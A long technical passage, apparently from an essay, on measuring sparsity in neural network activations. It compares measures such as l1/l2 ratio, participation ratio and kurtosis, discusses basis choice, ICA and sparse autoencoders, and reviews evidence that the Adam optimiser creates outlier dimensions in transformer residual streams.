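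The same ambiguity arises in biology. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) cites an estimate that the connectivity of a human brain is about 170 times sparser than that of a rat brain. The fraction of possible connections that exist falls whenever the number of neurons grows faster than the number of connections per neuron, so the estimate doesn't imply that human neurons have fewer connections.

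Hurley and Rickard tested how measures behave as vectors get longer by drawing more and more numbers from a Poisson distribution with mean 5. Most of these numbers are similar in size, so the vectors are not sparse. After they rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, three of the fifteen converged: the Hoyer measure, the Gini index and κ4. The general rule puts the Hoyer measure's limit at 1 − 5/√30, or 0.09, which is below the Gaussian baseline. The convergence of κ4 is less useful because κ4 is about 1.73/n here and would converge to 0 for any distribution with a finite fourth moment. The uncentred kurtosis converges to 1.73, which does describe the distribution.

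### One large entry and a lot of noise

Width can change which of two vectors is sparser. For example, a vector with 4,096 entries and an energy of 1 might have 90 percent of its energy in one entry and the other 10 percent spread as Gaussian noise over the remaining 4,095.

The large entry is √0.9 ≈ 0.95. The noise has an l2 norm of √0.1 ≈ 0.32, and its l1 norm is about 51.06 times that, or 16.15. The whole vector therefore has an l1 norm of 17.1 and an l2 norm of 1, so r² is about 292. In the participation ratio the noise almost disappears, because the fourth powers of its entries add up to less than 0.00001:

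PR ≈ 1 / 0.9² ≈ 1.2.

Both measures give 100 for a vector of 100 equal entries and 3,996 zeros. The vector with one dominant entry is about three times less sparse than this one by r², but about 80 times sparser by the participation ratio.

The next table repeats the calculation at other widths, always with 90 percent of the energy in one entry.

| n | r² | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 63 | 1.2 |
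| 4,096 | 292 | 1.2 |
| 65,536 | 4,296 | 1.2 |

At n = 768, r² is below 100, so both measures rank this vector as sparser than one with 100 equal entries. The rankings start to differ at n ≈ 1,300, because spreading the noise's fixed share of the energy over more entries increases the l1 norm. For very large n, r² is close to 0.1 · 2n/π, which is the noise's own effective number multiplied by its share of the energy.

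The better measure depends on what the small entries do. If they are noise, the vector has one active entry and r² is badly misleading. If they jointly carry information that later layers use, the participation ratio doesn't reflect it. Neither measure can distinguish these cases, but comparing the two can show when the small entries need checking. r² divided by the participation ratio is 1 for equal entries, 1.9 for Gaussian noise and 3 for a Laplace distribution. Here it is about 237, which suggests that a few entries hold most of the energy and many small ones hold most of the l1 norm. It would make sense to remove the largest entries, measure the rest again, and test whether setting the small ones to zero harms the model.

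### The untrained network as a second baseline

Measured sparsity can be far from the random-rotation baseline even when the network has learned nothing. In an untrained layer with Gaussian random weights and no biases, each neuron applies the nonlinearity to a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. For any fixed input to the layer, these sums are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, so we can calculate what the nonlinearity does to them.

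A ReLU sets half of them to zero. If the Gaussian has variance 1, the outputs have mean 1/√(2π) and mean square ½, so

r² ≈ n · (1/(2π)) / ½ = n/π ≈ 0.32n.

This is half the baseline for a random direction. The fourth powers average 3/2, so the uncentred kurtosis is (3/2)/(½)² = 6, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. If we randomly rotated these outputs, r² would return to about 0.64n. The neuron basis of a ReLU layer is therefore sparser than a random basis from the start.

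The baseline depends on the nonlinearity. A squared ReLU produces the same zeros as a ReLU but makes the remaining values more unequal. In a SwiGLU layer, the baseline also depends on the scale of the inputs. When z is small, SiLU(z) is close to z/2, so the layer's outputs are roughly products of two Gaussian numbers. When the inputs are large, SiLU behaves like a ReLU. Between these extremes, r²/n falls steadily as the scale increases.

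| Untrained layer | r²/n | Hoyer measure, wide layer | Uncentred kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nonlinearity | 0.64 | 0.20 | 3 |
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.44 | 6 |
| Squared ReLU | 0.17 | 0.59 | 23 |
| SwiGLU, small inputs | 0.41 | 0.36 | 9 |
| SwiGLU, large inputs | 0.20 | 0.55 | 18 |

In a layer with a squared ReLU, random weights are enough to produce a Hoyer measure of 0.59 and a kurtosis of 23. Both values would look like strong evidence of sparse coding if compared only with Gaussian noise.

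Some trained layers are much sparser than this. In T5-Base, r² should be about 978 before training. After training, it averages at most 92, the average number of nonzero neurons. The squared-ReLU models that Zhu and colleagues examined show a similar change. With 92.7 percent zeros, Nemotron-H-8B has an average r²/n of at most 0.073, less than half the untrained value of 0.17. Its share of zeros is also stable, never averaging below 91.8 percent in any of 256 batches of evaluation data.

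The evidence is less clear for SwiGLU layers. If the Laplace distribution that Khaki and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B fit exactly, r² would be n/2. With n = 4,096, that is 27 standard deviations below the random-direction baseline but above the whole range for an untrained SwiGLU layer (0.20n to 0.41n), so the trained layer would be less sparse by this measure than one with random weights. However, a distribution can fit most values well and still miss the few largest, which could lower r² considerably, so the Laplace fit doesn't establish that training made the layer denser. It also gives no evidence that training made the layer sparser. Settling the question would require measuring r² on the same text in the trained model and in a copy with random weights.

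## What a change of basis does to sparsity

A rotation never changes a vector's l2 norm. If R is the matrix of the rotation, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, so

‖Rx‖₂² = xᵀRᵀRx = xᵀx = ‖x‖₂².

The l1 norm, by contrast, can change with the basis, and it doubled in the four-neuron example. The ratio r therefore depends on the basis as well as the vector, and so do the zero count, the participation ratio and the Gini index.

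For example, the activation vector (3, 4) has r = 1.4, just below the maximum of √2. In the basis made up of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same vector has coordinates (5, 0) and r = 1.

### A basis fitted to one vector

The same construction works for any nonzero vector x. The first direction of the new basis is x/‖x‖₂, and any n − 1 directions at right angles to it and to each other complete the basis. In this basis x has a single active coordinate, equal to its length. Rotating the basis further can give x any other coordinates with the same overall length, including coordinates that are all equal. So someone who chooses the basis after seeing the vector can get any r from 1 to √n, and we learn nothing about the network from the result.

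Making two vectors sparse in the same basis is harder than making one sparse. The change of basis that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) also turns (5, 0) into (3, −4), which raises the second vector's r from 1 to 1.4. Two vectors can each have a single active coordinate in the same orthonormal basis only if they are parallel or at right angles.

It is still too easy to find a basis that makes a handful of vectors sparse. We can choose the first direction along the first vector, the second direction so that the first two together contain the second vector, and so on. The k-th vector then has at most k nonzero coordinates. In such a basis, fifty vectors of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions would have at most 25.5 nonzero coordinates on average, although r² for such noise is normally about 2,608 in a basis that wasn't fitted to it.

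A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, so a search over rotations can easily overfit the sample. Sparsity becomes informative when it is measured in one fixed basis across many inputs, preferably inputs not used to choose that basis.

### Data that look the same in every basis

Some data, such as isotropic Gaussian data, are not sparse in any basis. Their coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, point out that any orthogonal transformation of such data has the same distribution as the original. The average r is therefore about 0.80√n in every basis chosen in advance. A search might find a basis that does slightly better on the sample it uses, but the gain would vanish on new data. Data with one active coordinate per input can also look this dense after a rotation, but reversing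 the rotation makes them sparse again.

Gaussian data with unequal variances are sparser in some bases than in others. If all the variance lies in 10 of 1,000 directions, every vector has at most 10 nonzero coordinates in a basis that includes those 10 directions. After a random rotation, r² would be about 640. But the same 10 coordinates are active on every input, so this is the same kind of sparsity neuron A produced in the five-neuron grid.

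### Searching by variance and by non-Gaussianity

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions like those 10. The data vary most along the first direction, and each later direction has the most variance of any at right angles to all the earlier ones. When the variance is the same in every direction, PCA can't determine which axes to use. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives a small example with four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variance is ½ in every direction, but each point has r = 1 in the original axes and r = √2 in axes rotated by 45 degrees.

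Independent component analysis (ICA) uses information that variance doesn't capture. In the standard example, two people talk in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. ICA estimates the voices from the recordings, without being given the weights, by assuming that the voices are statistically independent.

Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each one variance 1. Unlike a rotation, whitening stretches some directions and shrinks others. Dividing just the first entry of (10, 1, 1, 1) by 10 raises r² from 1.64 to 4, so sparsity measured on whitened vectors doesn't apply to the original vectors. After whitening, the algorithm only has to find a rotation, and it looks for the one that makes the coordinates least Gaussian.

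The reason is the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent quantities tend to be more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. Kurtosis shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a direction picks up the mixture y = q₁s₁ + … + qₙsₙ, where the sources sᵢ are independent with variance 1 and the squared weights add up to 1. The rules that Hyvärinen and Oja give for kurtosis imply

K(y) − 3 = Σ qᵢ⁴ (K(sᵢ) − 3).

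If all the sources have the same kurtosis, a direction that mixes them has an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) equal to the sources' excess divided by the participation ratio of the weights. A direction that mixes four sources equally keeps a quarter of the excess. A random direction in 768 dimensions keeps about 1/256 of it, so it looks almost Gaussian even if every source is very sparse.

This kurtosis is measured along one coordinate over many inputs, so it concerns per-neuron sparsity. There is also a close connection with the l1/l2 ratio of single vectors. According to Hyvärinen, a choice that works well in many applications is to maximise the sum, over all coordinates and inputs, of a smoothed version of −|u|, where u is the coordinate's value. Without the smoothing, this means choosing the rotation W that minimises

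Σₜ ‖Wzₜ‖₁ = Σₜ ‖zₜ‖₂ · r(Wzₜ),

where zₜ is the whitened vector for input t. The rotation can't change the lengths ‖zₜ‖₂. So this form of ICA searches for the basis with the lowest average r, giving longer vectors more weight.

Independence and sparsity don't always lead to the same basis. In the four-point example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each coordinate ±0.71, with all four combinations of signs equally likely. The rotated coordinates are therefore independent, unlike the original ones, but the rotated basis is the densest possible. A coordinate that is always ±0.71 is strongly non-Gaussian, but in the opposite direction from a sparse one, with a kurtosis of 1. This conflict weakens in higher dimensions. If exactly one of n coordinates is active at a time, each equally often and with either sign equally likely, the kurtosis along each axis is n, so for large n high kurtosis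 clearly distinguishes the sparse axes.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activation vectors per layer. They first divided each vector by its l2 norm so that a few long vectors wouldn't dominate the fit. Projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models. The ICA directions had the highest kurtosis, but this is weak evidence on its own because ICA selects for high kurtosis. The directions learned by published SAEs also had high kurtosis, which is stronger evidence because the SAEs weren't trained for it.

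Fitting noise probably explains little of the ICA result. A whitened vector in d dimensions has a typical length of √d, so a direction that points at one of N vectors gains about d²/N in kurtosis from that vector alone. For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768 and N = 1,000,000, the gain is only about 0.6. Three components that Liu and Han examined in the model's later layers exceed the Gaussian value by 23, 31 and 33.

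Annotators also tried to label 150 randomly chosen components and labeled 127 of them with high confidence. One of these, which responds to gaming language, scored 21.5 on a sentence about video game tactics and 0.16 on a sentence of the same form about a dinner party.

### Baker's rotations

In 2022, Garrett Baker searched for short circuits by using rotations to simplify the connections between layers. He tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network applies three linear maps, M₁, M₂ and M₃, with a nonlinearity after each of the first two. Inserting a rotation after a nonlinearity and the rotation's inverse before the next linear map leaves the network's output unchanged, but changes the coordinates of the activations between them.

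For each layer Baker computed the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. He started from the pixels, on the assumption that they already form a sensible basis, and proceeded as follows:

1. Find the rotation R₁ that makes the Jacobian from the pixels to the first layer's rotated outputs as sparse as possible.
2. Keep R₁ fixed, and find the R₂ that does the same for the Jacobian from those outputs to the second layer's.
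3. Repeat for the last layer.

He minimised his own sparsity penalty by gradient descent. To restrict the search to rotations, he used the matrix exponential of B − Bᵀ, which is a rotation for any matrix B.

In preliminary results, Baker found that the search could hardly make the first and last layers sparser, while the middle layer changed drastically. For the last layer, the search returned the identity matrix, meaning no rotation. He took this as some evidence that neighbouring layers share a basis. The evidence is weak because B = 0 gives the identity, so a search that started near B = 0 and got stuck would return the same result.

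A larger problem is that Baker took the Jacobian at a single input, which raises the same difficulty as fitting a basis to one vector. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons feeds another layer of 100, so that the Jacobian has 10,000 entries. By the QR decomposition, some rotation of the outputs always sets 4,950 of them to exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. If we may also rotate the inputs, the singular value decomposition leaves at most 100 nonzero entries. Finding a basis in which the Jacobian is sparse at one input is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything sparse. Baker knew that he would need a rotation that works for many inputs, but expected that searching for one directly would take a lot of computation.

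In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) note that the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian gives the sparsest connections for a single input. For a whole dataset, they stacked the Jacobians of all inputs into one tall matrix and used its singular vectors as a guess at the best common basis. They whitened the activations first and dropped directions that had no effect on the next layer.

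The guess worked well in small image classifiers. The connections were sparser than in the PCA basis for every layer and all five training runs. In the run described in detail, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

The results for language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight, noisy advantage. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others was hard to interpret.

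### The objection from superposition

Readers of Baker's proposal raised a more basic objection, which applies to any search for a better basis. It has three premises:

1. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.
2. The layer represents m features in n dimensions, and m is greater than n.
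3. To read a feature from one coordinate alone, that coordinate must respond to this feature and to no other.

A basis has only n coordinates, so at least m − n of the m features can't have one to themselves. In most cases, no feature can. A coordinate that is zero for every feature but one must be at right angles to the other m − 1 feature directions. No such coordinate exists if those directions span the whole space, as they almost certainly do when they are random. This holds for slanted or stretched bases as well as rotations, because the argument doesn't assume that the axes are at right angles to each other.

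The argument is valid, so any disagreement must be about its premises. One premise, that features are directions, is a hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues consider well supported. Their evidence that networks store more features than they have dimensions comes from toy models. They trained small networks to compress 20 features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, networks with a ReLU at the output stored more than five, along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this generalises to real networks.

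A shared direction doesn't have to mean a shared concept. In the example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single number, and its sign shows which of them is present. This limits one defence of Baker's approach, which is that a network using the same direction for dog heads and car fronts may have one concept that covers both, and that this concept should count as a single feature.

I think a better defence is that a basis can still be useful if it isolates some features approximately, though this may add little sparsity. Suppose a layer with n = 4,096 represents 4n features along nearly orthogonal directions, and a generous choice of basis gives n of them an axis each. If four equally strong features are active, on average one has an axis and the other three spread across all the coordinates like noise. Then r² is about 2,000, compared with 2,608 for pure noise, even though the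 vector combines only four features. Under heavy superposition, activations built from very few features can look dense in every basis.

### Measuring sparsity in a larger set of directions

The usual response is to stop using a basis and describe each activation vector with more than n directions. The vector then no longer determines the coefficients, so one has to search for directions and sparse coefficients together, which is called sparse coding.

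A large enough set of directions could include every activation vector, in which case each vector would have a single active coefficient. A count of active coefficients therefore needs controls to show that it reflects more than the size of the set.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, worked on this problem. Their method finds directions of length 1 and non-negative coefficients α that minimise the average of

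(squared reconstruction error) + λ‖α‖₁,

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. They wanted a measure that ignores the scale of the activations, changes smoothly and comes out near k when k features are fully active. Neither the number of nonzero coefficients nor the loss itself meets all three conditions, so they proposed two alternatives:

average coefficient norm = (average l1 norm of α) / (average largest coefficient),

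normalised loss = (average loss) / (λ · average largest coefficient).

The average coefficient norm is close to the l1 norm divided by the largest entry, a measure from Lopes's family. Deng and colleagues also define versions with other powers, but mostly use this one. The normalised loss adds a penalty, the squared reconstruction error divided by λ, to prevent a method from looking sparse by leaving out part of the activation. For instance, coefficients of 1, 1 and ½ give an average coefficient norm of 2.5. With λ = 0.1 and a squared error of 0.05, the normalised loss is 2.5 + 0.05/0.1 = 3.

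To test the measures, Deng and colleagues generated 16,384 vectors in 256 dimensions from 1,024 random feature directions and added a little noise. Each active feature had a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so they treated 10 active features as a true value of 5. Sparse coding with 2,048 directions recovered the true value closely until it reached about 20, after which both measures levelled off. The number of nonzero coefficients was too high.

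They also ran three kinds of data that don't come from sparse features:

- isotropic Gaussian vectors
- vectors with random directions and very uneven lengths
- vectors whose coordinates are all randomly 1 or −1

The vectors with uneven lengths are a good control because the variation in length gives every coordinate heavy tails without making any single vector sparser. The number of nonzero coefficients didn't reliably separate these vectors from the sparse data, and the plain loss didn't separate the Gaussian vectors from it. Both new measures separated all three kinds of data. They worked less well in 64 dimensions when 20 features were active, since 20 is a large fraction of 64.

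Deng and colleagues then examined token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer acts on them, in BERT, TinyStories, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. The normalised loss was far below its value for Gaussian data in every model. It rose with embedding width, but more slowly than the width itself. The directions were often interpretable. For example, the embedding of "season" in GPT-2 split into directions for television shows, seasons of the year and lengths of time.

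They also looked at the later layers of four small BERT models, using activations from Wikipedia abstracts. The embeddings were the sparsest, and sparsity fell with depth before recovering in the last layers. They used one λ for all layers of a model, so differences in activation scale could account for some of this pattern.

These results show that the activations are easier to describe with a few directions than isotropic noise is. But real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and Gaussian noise with the same uneven variance would also need fewer directions than isotropic noise. A control with the same variances and correlations as the embeddings would have been stricter. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a number of features from the normalised loss assumes that sparse linear features exist.

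### What followed

Researchers soon moved from this kind of sparse coding to SAEs, whose encoders compute the coefficients in one step instead of searching for them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes how later work trained SAEs at larger scale and changed their design to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Gated SAEs, for example, decide which latents are active separately from estimating how strong they are, and JumpReLU SAEs set every latent below a learned threshold to zero. To measure sparsity in SAEs, researchers went back to counting nonzero coefficients.

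In 2025, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* also applied Baker's idea of sparse connections to larger sets of directions. It penalized the Jacobian between the latents before and after a part of the model, so that each output latent depends on few input latents. The results suggest that language models acquire such sparse connections through training.

Learning a large set of directions takes a lot of computation. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which took more than 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. They propose ICA as a first look that needs less computation, and it works better than the superposition objection might suggest. When a classifier had to recognise a topic from only a few coordinates, ICA beat PCA and was competitive with published SAEs. ICA also did better than the SAEs at removing a topic by deleting a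 small number of components. When more components were deleted, the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better, because ICA can supply at most n components and soon runs out of relevant ones.

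## Kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis

Before searching for a better basis, it makes sense to check whether the existing axes are already special. In the residual stream they shouldn't be, since rotating the stream and every weight matrix that touches it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues test this by computing the kurtosis across the coordinates of each activation vector and averaging it over many tokens. ICA instead maximises the kurtosis of one coordinate over many inputs.

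### Why the coordinates should look Gaussian

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If no basis is privileged, each feature points in a random direction.
2. The coordinates of a random direction look like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, apart from a common scale.
3. An activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, and sums of independent Gaussian numbers are Gaussian.
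4. Therefore the coordinates of an activation vector should look Gaussian and have a kurtosis of 3.

The conclusion doesn't depend on how features are arranged relative to one another. This matters because the first premise is the easiest to doubt, since features with related meanings may well point in similar directions. Suppose training is equally likely to produce a model or any rotated copy of it. Then every activation vector points in a uniformly random direction. Its expected kurtosis, computed without subtracting the mean, is 3n/(n + 2), which is 2.995 for n = 1,280, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 for a single vector. An average well above 3 is therefore evidence that training favours some orientations over others.

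A kurtosis of 3 proves much less. Elhage and colleagues point out that features could lie exactly along the axes and still give a kurtosis of 3 if their strengths were Gaussian. A simpler example is a vector in which a third of the entries are 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and the rest are zero. Its kurtosis is exactly 3, although it is perfectly aligned with the axes. The l1/l2 ratio would distinguish this vector from a Gaussian one, since r² is n/3 for the first and about 0.64n for the second. Values below 3 also count against a random orientation. For example, a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers, has a kurtosis of 1.

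### Outlier dimensions and rotated training

Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in the residual streams of large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues followed up by looking for such coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of 131,072 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions.

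The kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3. The rotation is mainly a check that the measurement works, because it would bring the kurtosis of any activations close to 3.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the part of the model or its training that singles out the axes. One candidate was LayerNorm, a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Both operations depend on the choice of axes. They replaced LayerNorm with a form of RMSNorm that divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies it by a single learned number. The model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

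Rounding was another possible cause of the privileged basis. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But rotating all the weight matrices of a trained model barely changed its loss. To test whether rounding mattered during training, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, while the other used a different one for every read from the stream and every write to it.

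Both models performed about as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. In the model with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared after rotating the vectors back into the coordinates of the layers' weights. This model differs from the original only in its stream's coordinates and in rounding, so the result is evidence against the rounding explanation. In the model with separate rotations, the tails were small even in each layer's own coordinates. Large outliers therefore seem to need many layers whose weights share axes.

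This pointed to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimiser they had used, but said they had not conclusively shown it to be the cause.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

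−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Because of the division, a weight with a small gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient. On the first step, almost every weight moves by η.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step is −η(1, 1). If we use axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same gradient has coordinates (5, 0), and Adam's first step is −η(1, 0), which is −η(0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. So Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's.

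Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which optimisers have this problem. The analysis covers models that use two weight matrices U and V only through the product UVᵀ, so multiplying both by a rotation Q leaves the model unchanged. An optimiser respects rotation if a rotated start always leads to a correspondingly rotated result. A rule that uses only the current gradient G respects rotation exactly when its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G for some function H. This is because replacing G with GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged.

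Rotating the axes changes the results of ordinary Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor, but not those of SGD, Muon, Shampoo or a version of Adam with one shared step size for all weights. Ordinary Adam's results stay the same only when the axes are reordered or their signs are flipped.

Singh also tested this on attention, where each head depends on its query and key matrices only through their product. Two copies of a small transformer initially computed the same function, but one had its query and key matrices rotated. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed 10,000 times more than the outputs of two copies separated only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 percent. With SGD, the rotation made the copies differ no more than the perturbation did.

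These results show that Adam privileges a basis, but not that it creates outliers. A toy example in *Sliding Networks* (2026) illustrates the gap. The coordinates start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and one step of Adam adds η or −η to each with equal probability. Their kurtosis becomes

3 − 2η⁴/(1 + η²)²,

or 2.5 for η = 1. A step of SGD would add a multiple of another Gaussian number and leave the distribution Gaussian. So Adam breaks the symmetry at once, but here it makes the tails lighter, whereas in real models they become much heavier.

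### Training without Adam

The direct test is to train the same model with different optimisers. *S2D* (2026) describes such a comparison, using 12-million-parameter transformers trained on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Because SGD learns so slowly, the outliers could still come from fast training and not from the axes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimiser that avoids this problem. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. It still adapts the step size in each coordinate, but the coordinates no longer match the model's. The table shows the paper's results for a GPT-2 model with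 130 million parameters. The SGD run used eight times as many steps as the others.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam matches Adam's perplexity almost exactly and removes the outliers. This is strong evidence that, in this model, the outliers came from running Adam in the same coordinates as the residual stream.

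Optimisers that compute their own rotation have a similar effect. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated basis that it updates during training. They used a version of kurtosis that is 1, not 3, when all coordinates are equally large on average. For a language model with 125 million parameters, SOAP reduced this measure from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses the same measure and reports that a different second-order optimiser reduced outliers in image-compression networks.

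He et al. also reduced outliers without rotating anything, either by lowering the learning rate or by increasing Adam's ε. A larger ε makes Adam's step sizes more equal across weights.

Changing the optimiser only for fine-tuning has less effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight tasks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. A rotation-equivariant optimiser doesn't favour the existing axes, but it has no built-in tendency to remove outliers that are already there.

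### Adam is not the only cause

Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. These weights normally add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and it usually attends to the first token. They added 1 to the softmax's denominator, which lets the weights add up to less than 1. The table shows the kurtosis with each change for two types of model, both with about 130 million parameters.

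| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| New softmax | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam removes most of the excess kurtosis on later tokens but has little effect on the first token. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outlier activations are unrelated problems with separate solutions. The Llama 2 results don't fit this conclusion. In that model, OrthoAdam alone makes no difference, and the new softmax alone makes no difference on later tokens, but together they remove nearly all the excess.

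Normalisation can also bring the outliers back. In a GPT-2 model with OrthoAdam and the new softmax, kurtosis was 3.0 when the normalisation had a single learned scale. Giving each coordinate its own scale raised it to 381, and using LayerNorm raised it to 188. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out LayerNorm as the cause because the outliers remained without it. That shows LayerNorm isn't necessary for outliers, but it can still be enough to produce them when Adam's effect is absent.

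He et al. reached a similar conclusion by changing the architecture and keeping Adam. They removed the normalisation layers, scaled down each layer's contribution to the residual stream, and added a separate mechanism to keep attention stable. At 7 billion parameters, the modified model had the same loss as a standard transformer, but their kurtosis measure stayed below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard model.

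Once outliers exist, the residual stream helps preserve them. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves that adding a layer's output to the stream doesn't average away excess kurtosis the way mixing many coordinates does. For example, if a layer adds independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance as the existing coordinates, a quarter of the excess kurtosis remains, whereas a random rotation would remove almost all of it.

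### High kurtosis without selective neurons

Even when kurtosis is high, features may not lie along the axes. If one coordinate holds a share e of a vector's energy and the other n − 1 are Gaussian noise, the kurtosis is about

ne² + 3(1 − e)².

With n = 1,280, a single coordinate ten times as large as the noise raises the kurtosis from 3 to 9.3, even though it holds only 7 percent of the energy.

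Later tokens in the unmodified GPT-2 model had an average kurtosis of 142. At GPT-2 Small's width of 768, this value could come from one coordinate that holds 43 percent of the energy on every token, with noise in the others, or from five or six active coordinates of equal magnitude that differ from token to token. r² would be about 300 in the first case and 5 or 6 in the second.

In several models, the outliers look more like one coordinate that is always large. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (Nazari, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained with softmax attention develop a dominant residual coordinate whose size is nearly constant across tokens. Removing this coordinate from the input to the attention layers of one model raised perplexity by 2,765 percent, while replacing it with its average over tokens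 raised perplexity by only 7.9 percent. The model therefore depends heavily on the coordinate but little on how it varies from token to token. Outliers were weaker in models trained with the same recipe that used a recurrent layer with decaying memory instead of softmax attention.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, measures the size of outliers with excess kurtosis and their structure with a separate ratio. To compute the ratio, Vemula averages the absolute value of each coordinate over tokens and divides the largest average by the median. The ratio was 28 in a standard transformer with 290 million parameters. The same coordinate was the largest in 92 percent of layers, and it was about as large on the first token as on the others.

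Researchers disagree about whether models need these outliers. *S2D* calls their extreme size mainly an artefact of optimisation. Vemula argues that they serve a function, because a model with a separate, protected stream for its output rebuilt an outlier there. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish what a particular trained model relies on from what models need in general. Removing the dominant coordinate can ruin a model that learned to use it, but Kaul and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without outliers that had slightly lower perplexity than its counterpart with them (13.3 against 13.4).

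### Separating outliers from selective neurons

To help show where high kurtosis comes from, one can also recompute it after subtracting each coordinate's average over tokens, recompute it after dropping the coordinates that are largest on average, or measure each neuron's kurtosis over many tokens. The first subtraction differs from the one in the usual kurtosis formula, which removes the average over the coordinates of one vector.

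The table shows the results of these checks for three made-up layers, each with 1,000 coordinates. In the last layer, five randomly chosen coordinates are active on each token, with equal sizes and random signs.

| Layer | Kurtosis per token | After subtracting averages | After dropping the largest coordinate | Kurtosis of a typical neuron over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate is always 30, the rest are noise with variance 1 | 225 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
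| One coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation 30, the rest are noise with variance 1 | 175 | 175 | 3 | 3 |
| Five random coordinates are active | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

All three layers have a very high kurtosis per token, but only the last has selective neurons. Subtracting each coordinate's average isn't enough to identify that layer, because an outlier coordinate can also vary more than the others. This seems to happen in practice, since He and colleagues report that centring the activations made no qualitative difference to their measure.

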